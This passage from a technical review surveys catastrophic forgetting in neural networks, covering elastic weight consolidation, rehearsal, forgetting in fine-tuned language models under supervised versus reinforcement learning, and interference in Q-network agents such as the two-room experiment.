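Both versions make the network less flexible as tasks accumulate. After patterns A and B, the Fisher values for the three-weight unit add up to (1, 2, 1), so no weight remains free to change for a third pattern. Schwarz and colleagues measured this effect on six Atari games. After learning one to five other games, a network with separate EWC penalties reached only 50% to 55% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone, compared with 98% to 125% without protection.

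They avoided this by letting a second network learn each new game without any penalty, then training the main network to imitate it under EWC. When they reset the second network before each game, it reached 125% to 129% of the single-game score.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found a more extreme limit in a linear network with 1,000 weights that memorized random patterns. EWC preserved more patterns than plain gradient descent as the network approached its capacity, but fewer once the number of patterns exceeded that capacity. They warned that a full network could lose all its memories at once and become unable to store new ones. They did not see this in their digit or Atari experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity.

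### Comparisons with rehearsal

EWC's performance also depends on how researchers calculate the Fisher information. Many use only the correct label for each old example, a shortcut called the empirical Fisher. The linear unit's error on A is zero after training, so its empirical Fisher would be zero for every weight and give no protection. The problem is milder for classifiers. If a network choosing between two labels gives the right one a probability of 0.99, the empirical Fisher is about a hundredth of the exact value.

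Wiest (2026) points out in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that old examples the network fits well contribute almost nothing to the Fisher values, even though later training can still make the network forget them. A larger λ can compensate if all the values are too small, but not if some examples count far less than others. In van de Ven's tests, the choice between the exact and empirical Fisher made only a small difference once λ was tuned. On ten classes of colour photographs learned two at a time, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical one and 69.5% without EWC.

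*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) likewise finds that vanishing gradients make EWC underestimate the importance of weights. The paper proposes reversing the network's output scores when calculating importance, a change that consistently outperformed standard EWC across several benchmarks.

When old examples can be stored, rehearsal can do much better than EWC. In *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026), average accuracy was 51.4% with plain sequential training, 71.6% with EWC and 94.0% with rehearsal of 200 stored examples per task. Training on all the tasks together gave 95%, so EWC prevented a little less than half of the accuracy loss from sequential training, and rehearsal prevented nearly all of it.

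Rehearsal has a particular advantage over weight penalties when a network must choose among the classes of every task it has learned. Farquhar and Gal found that weight penalties fail in this setting, and *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) finds the same even when a pretrained network supplies good enough features. A likely reason is that, without stored examples of the old classes, the network never sees old and new classes together and so has nothing from which to learn the boundary between them.

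EWC is more attractive when old data are unavailable or hard to reuse. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, need experience from the agent's current policy, which stored old experience cannot provide. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting in a PPO agent, but the agent's performance on earlier tasks still fell, and changing the settings made little difference. Researchers have also tried EWC on a pretrained agent for the dungeon game NetHack.

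EWC can also work well with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps most of a large pretrained network fixed and trains only a small set of added weights. On most of the datasets in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026), EWC with one shared set of added weights outperformed methods that gave each task its own set.

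## Forgetting in fine-tuned language models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and in the process it picks up facts, languages, arithmetic, programming and much else. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller set of data, for example to make it follow instructions or solve maths problems. When researchers test for forgetting, the old task is everything the model could do before fine-tuning. No test covers all of that, so they use a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, as a sample.

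### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that loses twelve correct answers and gains twelve others scores the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that this is still a loss, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. They measure forgetting, F, as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and gain, or backward transfer, as the share that go from wrong to right.

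Most of their benchmarks are multiple choice, so some answers change by luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If a is the share of correct answers, luck then accounts for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all answers, and the corrected measure is

forgetting = F − (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but loses twelve answers and gains twelve. By the formula, it originally knew 60 answers and guessed ten. Luck explains 10% × 30% = 3% of the changes, which leaves forgetting of 9%, while the average score shows none.

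The correction can be too small. If training changes nothing and the model guesses again on the 40 questions it never knew, an average of 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 correct answers will become wrong. The formula removes only 3, because it treats the later mistakes as spread over all 100 questions. A result of 4% or 5% could therefore be mostly guesswork. However, real models do not guess evenly, and Harmon and colleagues found the same overall trends with a stricter count, limited to questions on which two runs of a model agreed.

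### What released models lose

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on about 100 subject tests. Most came from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two families whose weights anyone can download. Some of the results were as follows, with sizes in billions of weights (B):

| Model after training | What the training added | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
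| Qwen 2.5 Instruct (7B) | Following instructions | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (7B) | Further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | Further pretraining on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen (7B) | Step-by-step reasoning | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| s1.1 (32B) | Reasoning, from a small dataset | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Reasoning about code, from a large dataset | 17.7% | 6.7% |
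| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics, from a large dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting below 10% as low, but they measure it as a percentage of all the questions, including those the model could never answer. They estimate that the 7B Qwen model could answer 58.6% of the questions before instruction tuning, so it forgot about 14% of the answers it could originally give. OpenMath2 forgot more than half of its original answers.

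Losses varied by subject. When Llama 3.1 (8B) learned to follow instructions, it lost 25.3% on questions about culture and 5.9% on science and technology. The culture group has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, so its result is weak evidence about culture in general. Larger models usually forgot less. For the Coder models, forgetting from instruction training fell from 13.0% at 3B to 8.4% at 32B.

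Most of the earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues list had found severe forgetting at these stages of training. Harmon and colleagues attribute the gap between those findings and their own to differences in how the models were trained. Continual-learning experiments often teach narrow tasks one after another, whereas developers train many released models on a broad mixture. Among the reasoning models, those trained on mixed data tended to forget less than those trained only on maths or code. A broad mixture probably includes material related to what the model already knows, and so works partly like interleaved training.

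The prompt format also affects how much a model seems to have forgotten. When Harmon and colleagues asked the Coder models a plain question in chat format, the models often buried the answer in code and so seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Much of this apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt began with a few worked examples. Researchers who use only one kind of prompt may mistake a change in the format of the answers for lost knowledge.

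Selection may also partly explain the low figures. Developers can try many training runs and release the one that did best on benchmarks, so a survey of released models may miss the worst forgetting. The item-by-item measure does not explain the low figures, since it showed more forgetting than average scores did.

Harmon and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after training. It helped slightly with OpenThinker, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by only 1.8% of their overall size. With OpenThinker3, where the change was about 20%, the averaged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

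### Teaching the same skill in two ways

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a written answer to each prompt and trains it to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Harmon and colleagues saw no systematic difference in forgetting between the two methods, but their models also differed in starting point, size and data.

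Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, controlled for these differences. They trained the same model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with both methods, using the same prompts to teach it mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. Stronger models wrote the answers for supervised training in mathematics and chemistry. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct results and included no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering abilities such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming.

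They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted new skill against old, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly level as the new skill improved. With supervised training, they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on opening and closing drawers. Supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost old abilities as they became accurate at chemistry, so greater size did not prevent forgetting.

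Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict the forgetting under both methods. The best they found was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the original model's probabilities P and the fine-tuned model's probabilities Q over the possible outputs y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose the original model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the fine-tuned model gives "yes" with probability 0.9. Then

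KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If the two models behaved identically, the divergence would be zero. If the probability of "no" fell to 0.01, the divergence would be 1.61, and it grows without limit as the new model's probability of giving an answer that the original often gave approaches zero. Swapping P and Q changes the results to 0.37 and 0.64 in these two cases, and the swapped divergence can never exceed 0.69 here.

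Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(P‖Q) on prompts from the new task, so they needed no old data to predict forgetting. They tested the prediction most thoroughly on a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 71% for the language models.

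Other measures did worse on the digits. The total change in the weights accounted for 34% of the variation. A small change could cause forgetting, and a large one could leave old abilities intact. Weighting the changes by Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, raised the figure to 58%, and changes in the hidden activations accounted for 52% to 55%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried lowering the divergence directly, to test whether this reduces forgetting or the two are only correlated. They calculated which correct labels for the digit task were closest to the network's original predictions, and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself. Both findings suggest that the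 answers a model learns to give matter more than the training algorithm.

### Training on the model's own answers

A result from Shenfeld and colleagues helps explain why reinforcement learning may stay closer to the original model than supervised training does. They prove that, under idealized conditions, rewarding correct answers leads to the policy nearest the original among those that always answer correctly. Suppose a model gives answer X with probability 0.6, Y with 0.2 and Z with 0.2, and only X and Y are correct. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning keeps X and Y in their old proportions, at 0.75 and 0.25. If a teacher always writes Y, supervised training instead pushes the probability of Y towards 1. The KL divergence, measured from the new policy to the original, is 0.22 in the first case and approaches 1.61 in the second.

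Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training because it uses on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the current model. It can therefore strengthen only answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. Unlike supervised training, it also makes wrong answers less likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately on chemistry. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning. A method that made wrong answers less likely but took all its examples from other sources behaved like supervised training.

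Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or combine given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one of these tasks, they tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on safety. For the larger models, the changes in percentage points were as follows:

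| Model and new task | Supervised: new-task gain | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: new-task gain | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
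| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means that the other scores rose slightly. On instructions, supervised training produced the larger gain, so learning more could explain part of the difference in forgetting there. It cannot explain the arithmetic results, where reinforcement learning produced more than twice the gain of supervised training and caused no forgetting on average.

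Chen and colleagues removed other parts of the reinforcement learning method to see whether they were the reason it caused little forgetting. Dropping its penalty on KL divergence from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, usually learned less but also forgot little.

Forgetting depended on when the training data was generated. In one version of supervised training, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the model before training, kept the correct ones and trained on those. This still caused severe forgetting. When they instead sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the Qwen models did at least as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised training and forgot little or nothing.

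Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the failure of the fixed answers. Under their theory, keeping only correct answers from the original model gives the nearest correct target. Yet a 1B Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points elsewhere, and its KL divergence was large, at 39.3. The model may have learned to reproduce the few answers sampled for each prompt instead of the wider distribution they came from. Training on a finite sample can overshoot the ideal target that the theory describes.

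Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When the same Llama model learned from a stronger model's answers instead, it diverged more (48.4) but lost less on other tasks (28.9 points). The low correlation may come partly from combining tasks whose divergences are on very different scales. Supervised training produced divergences of 3 to 48 on general knowledge and about 800 to 1,250 on arithmetic. For every combination of model and task they reported, reinforcement learning still produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

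Their simulation, which used simple bell curves in place of language models, suggests that the advantage has limits. A counterpart of reinforcement learning moved one part of the model's distribution towards the new task and left the part representing old knowledge almost unchanged, but it began to forget as well when they put the new task further away. An on-policy method cannot easily learn answers that the model almost never produces.

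### Looking inside the model

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, asked whether reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's internal machinery than supervised training does. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched for the heads that Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct used to answer chemistry questions and found 297, about half of all its heads. A new search found 52% of these again after supervised training and 68% after reinforcement learning.

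The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old abilities, although its KL divergence from the original was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that output divergence does not fully predict forgetting. This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because the new study measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. It also applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already been through supervised training, so the two methods started from different models.

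The evidence about circuits is weaker than it appears. The circuit in the supervised model contained 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit, not far below the observed 52%. For reinforcement learning, chance overlap is about 51%, compared with an observed 68%. The experiment also needs to measure how closely two circuit searches would agree on an unchanged model. And since the circuits were for chemistry, the new task, their survival does not show that circuits for older abilities survived.

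### Spare capacity and self-generated replay

On-policy training limits how much a model changes, but it does not rehearse the old material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested rehearsal using text that the model generated itself. Robins's pseudorehearsal had to use random inputs because his networks could not produce realistic ones. A language model can write both the input and its continuation, so its rehearsal material can closely resemble its original training data.

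The method works in three steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, save a copy of the model and have it generate a collection of text.
2. During fine-tuning, pass some of this text through both the saved copy and the model in training, and calculate the KL divergence between their predictions for each next word.
3. Minimize the loss on the new task plus λ times this divergence, where λ sets how strongly to protect the old predictions.

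Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. The model completely lost the earlier tasks under ordinary training but kept them all when it was also trained on replayed samples of its own output. They then fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text. Replaying the model's own output protected its predictions on general text as well as replaying the real pretraining data did. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

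Marek and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta has not published the model's pretraining data, but when they gave the model only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages resembling web pages, research papers and programs, even though it had been trained for conversation. Using these passages for the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

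Replacement text from another model's pretraining data worked just as well with the KL penalty. But when the researchers trained the model to predict the actual next words in that text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that predicting those words made it learn another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions, whatever the text.

Replay cannot create room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give a model with 6 million weights a capacity of 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They trained two models of this size mainly on English, one with 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight and the other with 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With replay, the first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second was nearly full, and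 it got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. A stronger penalty protected the English but stopped the model from reaching the target for Spanish.

This helps explain why size can matter in one study and not in another. At a given level of pretraining performance, larger models in these experiments had more spare capacity and forgot less. But spare capacity alone does not determine what a model preserves, and replay reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. The supervised models in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison had no signal for what to preserve at any size.

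Replay also allows a higher learning rate. Without replay, lowering the rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more training steps. Marek and colleagues combined replay with a high rate and reached the same performance on the new task much sooner, with little forgetting.

OpenAI used a form of replay with real data when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Reinforcement learning from human ratings had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed much of the decline and worked better than increasing the KL penalty alone.

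### Hidden or erased?

As with the smaller networks, a model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge. Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning can change which task the model infers from a prompt. A model trained on one kind of task may then treat other prompts as examples of it. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of this work, a carefully chosen prompt can recover the lost behaviour. They also cite studies in which a little retraining revived it.

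If a prompt restores an ability that a model seemed to have lost, the model must still have had it, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged. Recovery through retraining is weaker evidence, because the retraining could teach some of the ability again. To judge how much the model retained, one needs to know how quickly a comparable model would learn the material for the first time, as with the savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured.

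Worked examples restored many of the Coder models' answers, which shows that much apparent forgetting can be of this hidden kind. Gains can be equally misleading. Harmon and colleagues think some of the improvement after instruction training came from easier access to knowledge the model already had.

Hidden knowledge probably does not explain all the forgetting. The Coder models still lost 6.4% to 8.0% of answers when prompted with examples, though a better prompt might have recovered more. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changed their models' representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score that equals 1 when the similarities between paragraphs are unchanged. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised training, so supervised training changed more than the format of the answers. However, a changed representation can still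 contain the old information. The strongest evidence for erasure comes from Marek and colleagues' nearly full model, which seems to have lacked the capacity to keep all its English while learning Spanish.

Whether an ability is hidden or erased makes little immediate difference to someone who asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong answer, but it affects how the ability can be restored. A better prompt or brief retraining may bring back a hidden ability, while an erased one has to be learned again from data.

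Later fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among their old tasks because earlier work had found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when users do not intend it. On Harmon and colleagues' combined tests of safety and truthfulness, forgetting ranged from 0.9% for a model that fine-tuning had barely changed to 19.5% for OpenMath2. Those tests include multiple-choice questions about ethics and law, so they do not directly measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that on-policy training is less likely to damage safeguards, but they report average losses over all the old tasks, which could hide a loss of safety. Replaying general text may not protect safeguards either if the text contains few situations in which the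 model should refuse. Developers therefore need to test safety again after fine-tuning, even when the new task is unrelated to safety.

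## A value network that forgets a room it has left

A network learning digits or sums trains on supplied correct answers, but an agent learning a value function has to correct its estimates from its own experience. Once the agent moves to another part of its world, it may stop correcting its estimates for the part it left, while training continues to change the weights that the old and new estimates share.

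### Learning values from other values

Most agents discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts as 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Let V(s) be the estimated value of state s, r the reward for the next step, and s′ the state that follows. The temporal-difference (TD) error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are the target. Suppose an agent values its current state at 5, moves on without a reward, and values the new state at 8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 7.2 and the TD error is 2.2, so training raises the estimate for the first state. Using one estimate to compute the target for another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting for a game to end.

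To choose between actions, an agent can learn a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Q-learning replaces V(s′) in the target with the highest value of any action available in s′. The agent usually takes the action it values most, but occasionally takes a random one to try alternatives. A network that computes these values is called a Q-network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which was later used in the ten-game test of elastic weight consolidation. The DQN takes the last four frames of a game as input and has one output for each action.

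Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, describe two common ways to steady this training. A target network is an older copy of the Q-network that computes the values in the targets. Its weights stay fixed for many updates, and then the agent replaces them with the current ones. A replay buffer stores the agent's experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent trains on random samples from the buffer, so one update can combine experiences from many moments.

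### Why value functions are at risk

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons to expect interference even when an agent has only one task. One is that an agent's consecutive experiences are similar. A robot in a kitchen sees hundreds of views of the kitchen before it sees a corridor. Without a replay buffer, this amounts to training on one task after another, with no clear boundaries between them.

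The policy also determines what the agent sees. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that prefers moving left trains mostly on the left side of the game. If an update makes moving right look better, its training data then come mostly from the right. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, warns that this feedback can trap an agent in one region. An agent can also forget a place because it has learned to avoid it and no longer gets training data from it.

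The targets also change during training, unlike the fixed label for a picture of a 7, because a bootstrapped target depends on the current estimate for the next state. An error in one state's value can therefore spread to the states that lead to it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a state is correctly valued at 9 because it leads, without a reward, to a state worth 10. If interference lowers the estimate for the second state to 6, the target for the first falls to 5.4. The next time the agent passes through the first state, training will pull its estimate away from the correct value of 9.

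### Replay before deep Q-networks

In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992), Lin used experience replay mainly to speed up learning. His agents searched for food and avoided enemies in a world of 25 by 25 cells. Lin thought it wasteful to learn from each experience once and throw it away, since some were rare and others, such as collisions with enemies, were harmful. Replay made his agents learn much faster but had little effect on how well they eventually played.

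Lin was already aware of interference. Practising a bad action changes only that action's value in a look-up table, but he wrote that updating a network for one state affects its outputs for many or all other states, so repeated practice on bad experiences can lower the estimates for good actions too. He gave each action its own network and did not replay actions that the current policy would almost never choose. His agents replayed experiences from only their latest 100 plays, favouring the most recent. This suited an agent whose policy was improving, but did little to protect its value estimates for places it had not visited for a long time.

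Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, believed that interference was the main reason why Q-learning with networks was unreliable and typically needed tens of thousands of episodes (complete attempts at a task). His method works as follows:

1. Store every transition the agent experiences.
2. Use the current network to calculate a target for each stored transition.
3. Train the network on all these targets together.
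4. Calculate new targets with the updated network and repeat.

The method interleaves training on everything the agent has seen. On the Mountain Car task, all 20 runs produced a policy that reached the goal from each of 1,000 test positions. They needed an average of 71 episodes, or about 2,800 steps. Less forgetting may not explain the whole improvement, because the method also reused each experience many times and trained the network with a faster algorithm.

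Riedmiller also added artificial examples from the goal region, where the remaining cost is known to be zero. These examples kept the estimates in that region near zero, and the estimates for all other states depend on those. They resemble Robins's pseudoitems, except that their targets are correct because they come from the definition of the task.

Training on all past experience takes more computation as that experience accumulates. Mnih and colleagues instead trained on small random batches from a buffer that held only the latest million frames. Their agents played for 10 million frames, so by the end the buffer contained only the last tenth of their experience.

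### Two rooms with opposite routes

Liu and colleagues built a small world of two unconnected rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 cells, to show what can happen after an agent leaves a place. In room one, the agent starts at the top left and should reach the bottom right as quickly as possible. In room two, it should do the reverse, so cells with high values in one room have low values in the other. The agent always observes its position and room, so one network could in principle represent both sets of values.

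The separation also makes forgetting easy to identify, because nothing the agent learns in room two can alter the best route or the optimal values in room one. In a connected world, an old estimate may change for a good reason. If an agent finds a shortcut, for example, it should raise its estimates for the places that lead there.

A third of the way through training, Liu and colleagues moved the agent from room one to room two but kept testing its current policy in room one. The DQN's performance in room one collapsed as it trained in room two. A linear Q-learning agent with tile coding kept its performance in room one while it learned room two.

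Tile coding turns a position into a list of zeros and ones by laying several overlapping grids over the space. In an example from Ghiassian and colleagues, three grids of 4 by 4 tiles give 48 inputs, and each position switches on the tile that contains it in each grid. Because nearby positions share tiles, learning about one also affects the other. Liu and colleagues' agent used separate tiles for the two rooms, so an update in room two changed none of the weights that room one depended on.

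Separate tiles also rule out transfer, which is a small loss when the rooms call for opposite routes. A bigger drawback is that tile coding scales poorly. With four tiles along each dimension, a grid over ten measurements would have more than a million tiles. As a compromise, Ghiassian and colleagues proposed giving a neural network tile-coded inputs instead of raw measurements. In their tests on classic control problems, this sped up learning and reduced interference when the network had to predict values.

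An earlier version of the two-room experiment also tested whether the agent could recover. In *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, Liu, White and colleagues (2020) trained agents for 10,000 steps in the first room and 70,000 in the second, then returned them to the first for the remaining 10,000. A DQN trained with the optimizer RMSProp did not regain the best policy in that time. One trained with Adam relearned the room, but more slowly than it had first learned it. As in Ashley and colleagues' clothing task, earlier learning hindered relearning instead of producing savings.

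### What the buffer still held

A DQN rehearses experiences from its buffer, so its collapse might suggest that replay does not prevent forgetting. That would follow only if the buffer still contained experiences from room one. The 2023 paper does not report the buffer size for the two-room experiment. In the same paper's tests of agents learning from scratch on other tasks, the buffers held 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 transitions. If buffers of these sizes were full of room-one experience at the move and always discarded the oldest transition, the share from room one would fall as follows:

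| Buffer size | After 1,000 steps in room two | After 5,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 50% | 0% |

In the 2020 schedule, any such buffer holding at most 70,000 transitions would have lost all its transitions from room one by the time the agent returned. The collapse may therefore show the effect of stopping rehearsal rather than a failure of rehearsal itself. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to keep a fixed share of room-one transitions in the buffer and compare the results.

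A small buffer can also retain old experience if it does not always discard the oldest transitions first. Reservoir sampling gives every past transition the same chance of being in the buffer. After 10,000 steps in one room and 70,000 in another, a reservoir of 1,000 would still contain about 125 transitions from the first room. Liu and colleagues used such a reservoir to measure interference, but not to train the agents.

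*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) cites earlier evidence that agents forget even within a single task, and that a large replay buffer mostly hides the problem. An agent's value estimates may therefore look stable only because it keeps relearning them.

### Measuring the damage from an update

Liu and colleagues wanted to detect interference during training, before it showed up as worse behaviour. They take a varied sample of stored transitions and calculate the squared TD error on each one before and after an update. The average change is the interference caused by that update, or zero if the average error fell:

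interference = max(0, average of [δ²_after − δ²_before])

Suppose the TD errors on three transitions are 1, −2 and 0.5 before an update and 0.5, −2.5 and 1 afterwards. The squared errors change by −0.75, 2.25 and 0.75, so the interference, which is the average change, is 0.75, even though the first estimate improved. Gradient alignment would predict roughly the same changes for small steps, but measuring the errors directly also captures curvature and requires less computation.

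Randomness in the rewards or next states adds to the squared TD error even when the value estimate is right. With a target network, this extra amount is the same before and after an update, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues used Deep Q-iteration, a version of DQN that keeps its policy fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time. They trained 360 agents with target networks and 360 without on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole, and Acrobot, in which it swings a jointed arm upwards. The agents differed in network size, buffer size and how long they kept each policy. For each agent, the researchers compared interference with degradation, which is how far performance fell below its earlier best. For both measures, they averaged only the worst 10% of values, because a few very harmful updates can destabilize an agent even if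 most do no harm.

Among agents with target networks, those with more interference had considerably more degradation. Agents without target networks were so unstable that many never learned well, which left little knowledge to interfere with. Networks with larger hidden layers tended to have more interference and degradation, so extra capacity did not protect these agents, although it had sometimes protected networks in the classification experiments. Liu and colleagues did not carefully control for exploration or for the contents of the buffers, so the correlation does not prove that interference caused the instability.

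The measure can also miss forgetting in a room the agent has left, because TD errors compare neighbouring estimates with each other rather than with the true values. If every value in a region falls by 4 and γ is 0.99, the discounted next estimate falls by 3.96, so the TD error changes by only 0.04. The full error of 4 appears only where the target stays fixed, for example where it is set by the reward for reaching the goal. A target network also keeps the targets fixed, but only until the agent copies the main network's new weights into it.

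### Preparing the weights for later updates

Their remedy, which they call online-aware learning, trains the network so that a series of future updates will leave the errors low. The version that worked best in their tests has four steps:

1. Save the current weights, θ.
2. Make several ordinary updates, each on a different random batch from the buffer, to reach temporary weights θ′.
3. Move the saved weights part of the way towards θ′, to θ + α(θ′ − θ), where α sets the distance.
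4. Continue from there and discard the temporary weights.

The temporary updates train the weights on several batches in turn. Taking only part of the combined step tends to favour weight changes that the batches have in common, much as Riemer and colleagues proposed when they trained networks to align gradients.

For agents without target networks, the method greatly reduced interference and degradation and improved performance on both tasks. Training on batches at least ten times larger did not achieve this, so the benefit did not come just from processing more data. Adding gradient alignment directly to the loss worked less well than the method. For agents with target networks, which were already more stable, the method helped clearly on Cartpole but only slightly on Acrobot.

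These tests do not show that the method would preserve the network's values for room one after the agent had left it. The temporary updates use transitions from the buffer, so once the buffer contains only room two, the method can no longer check how training affects room one. The weights it had already produced might still resist later forgetting, but Liu and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole and Acrobot, where the agent keeps returning to similar situations.

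### Wrong values and right choices

The collapse in room one was a collapse in behaviour, which is not the same as a loss of accuracy. Suppose an agent correctly values action A at 10 and action B at 9:

| Change in the estimates | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | A | 0 |
| Both fall by 4 | 6 | 5 | A | 4 |
| Only A falls by 2 | 8 | 9 | B | 2 |

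Lowering both values by 4 leaves the choice unchanged, while the smaller change to A alone reverses it. An update changes the choice only if it shifts the two values relative to each other by more than the gap between them. A test of behaviour would therefore miss the larger error, and a test of accuracy would rate that error as worse even though only the smaller one changes behaviour.

The larger error can still cause harm elsewhere. Suppose the agent must choose between entering this state, which is really worth 10, and another worth 7. If it estimates this state at 6, it will wrongly choose the other. The low estimate also enters the targets for earlier states. If all the values in a room drift by the same amount, the agent may therefore still act well inside the room but misjudge whether to go there.

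Small changes in ranking are very common. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changed after a single update in two kinds of agent playing Atari games. It changed in about 9% of states for one and 6% for the other. When they asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

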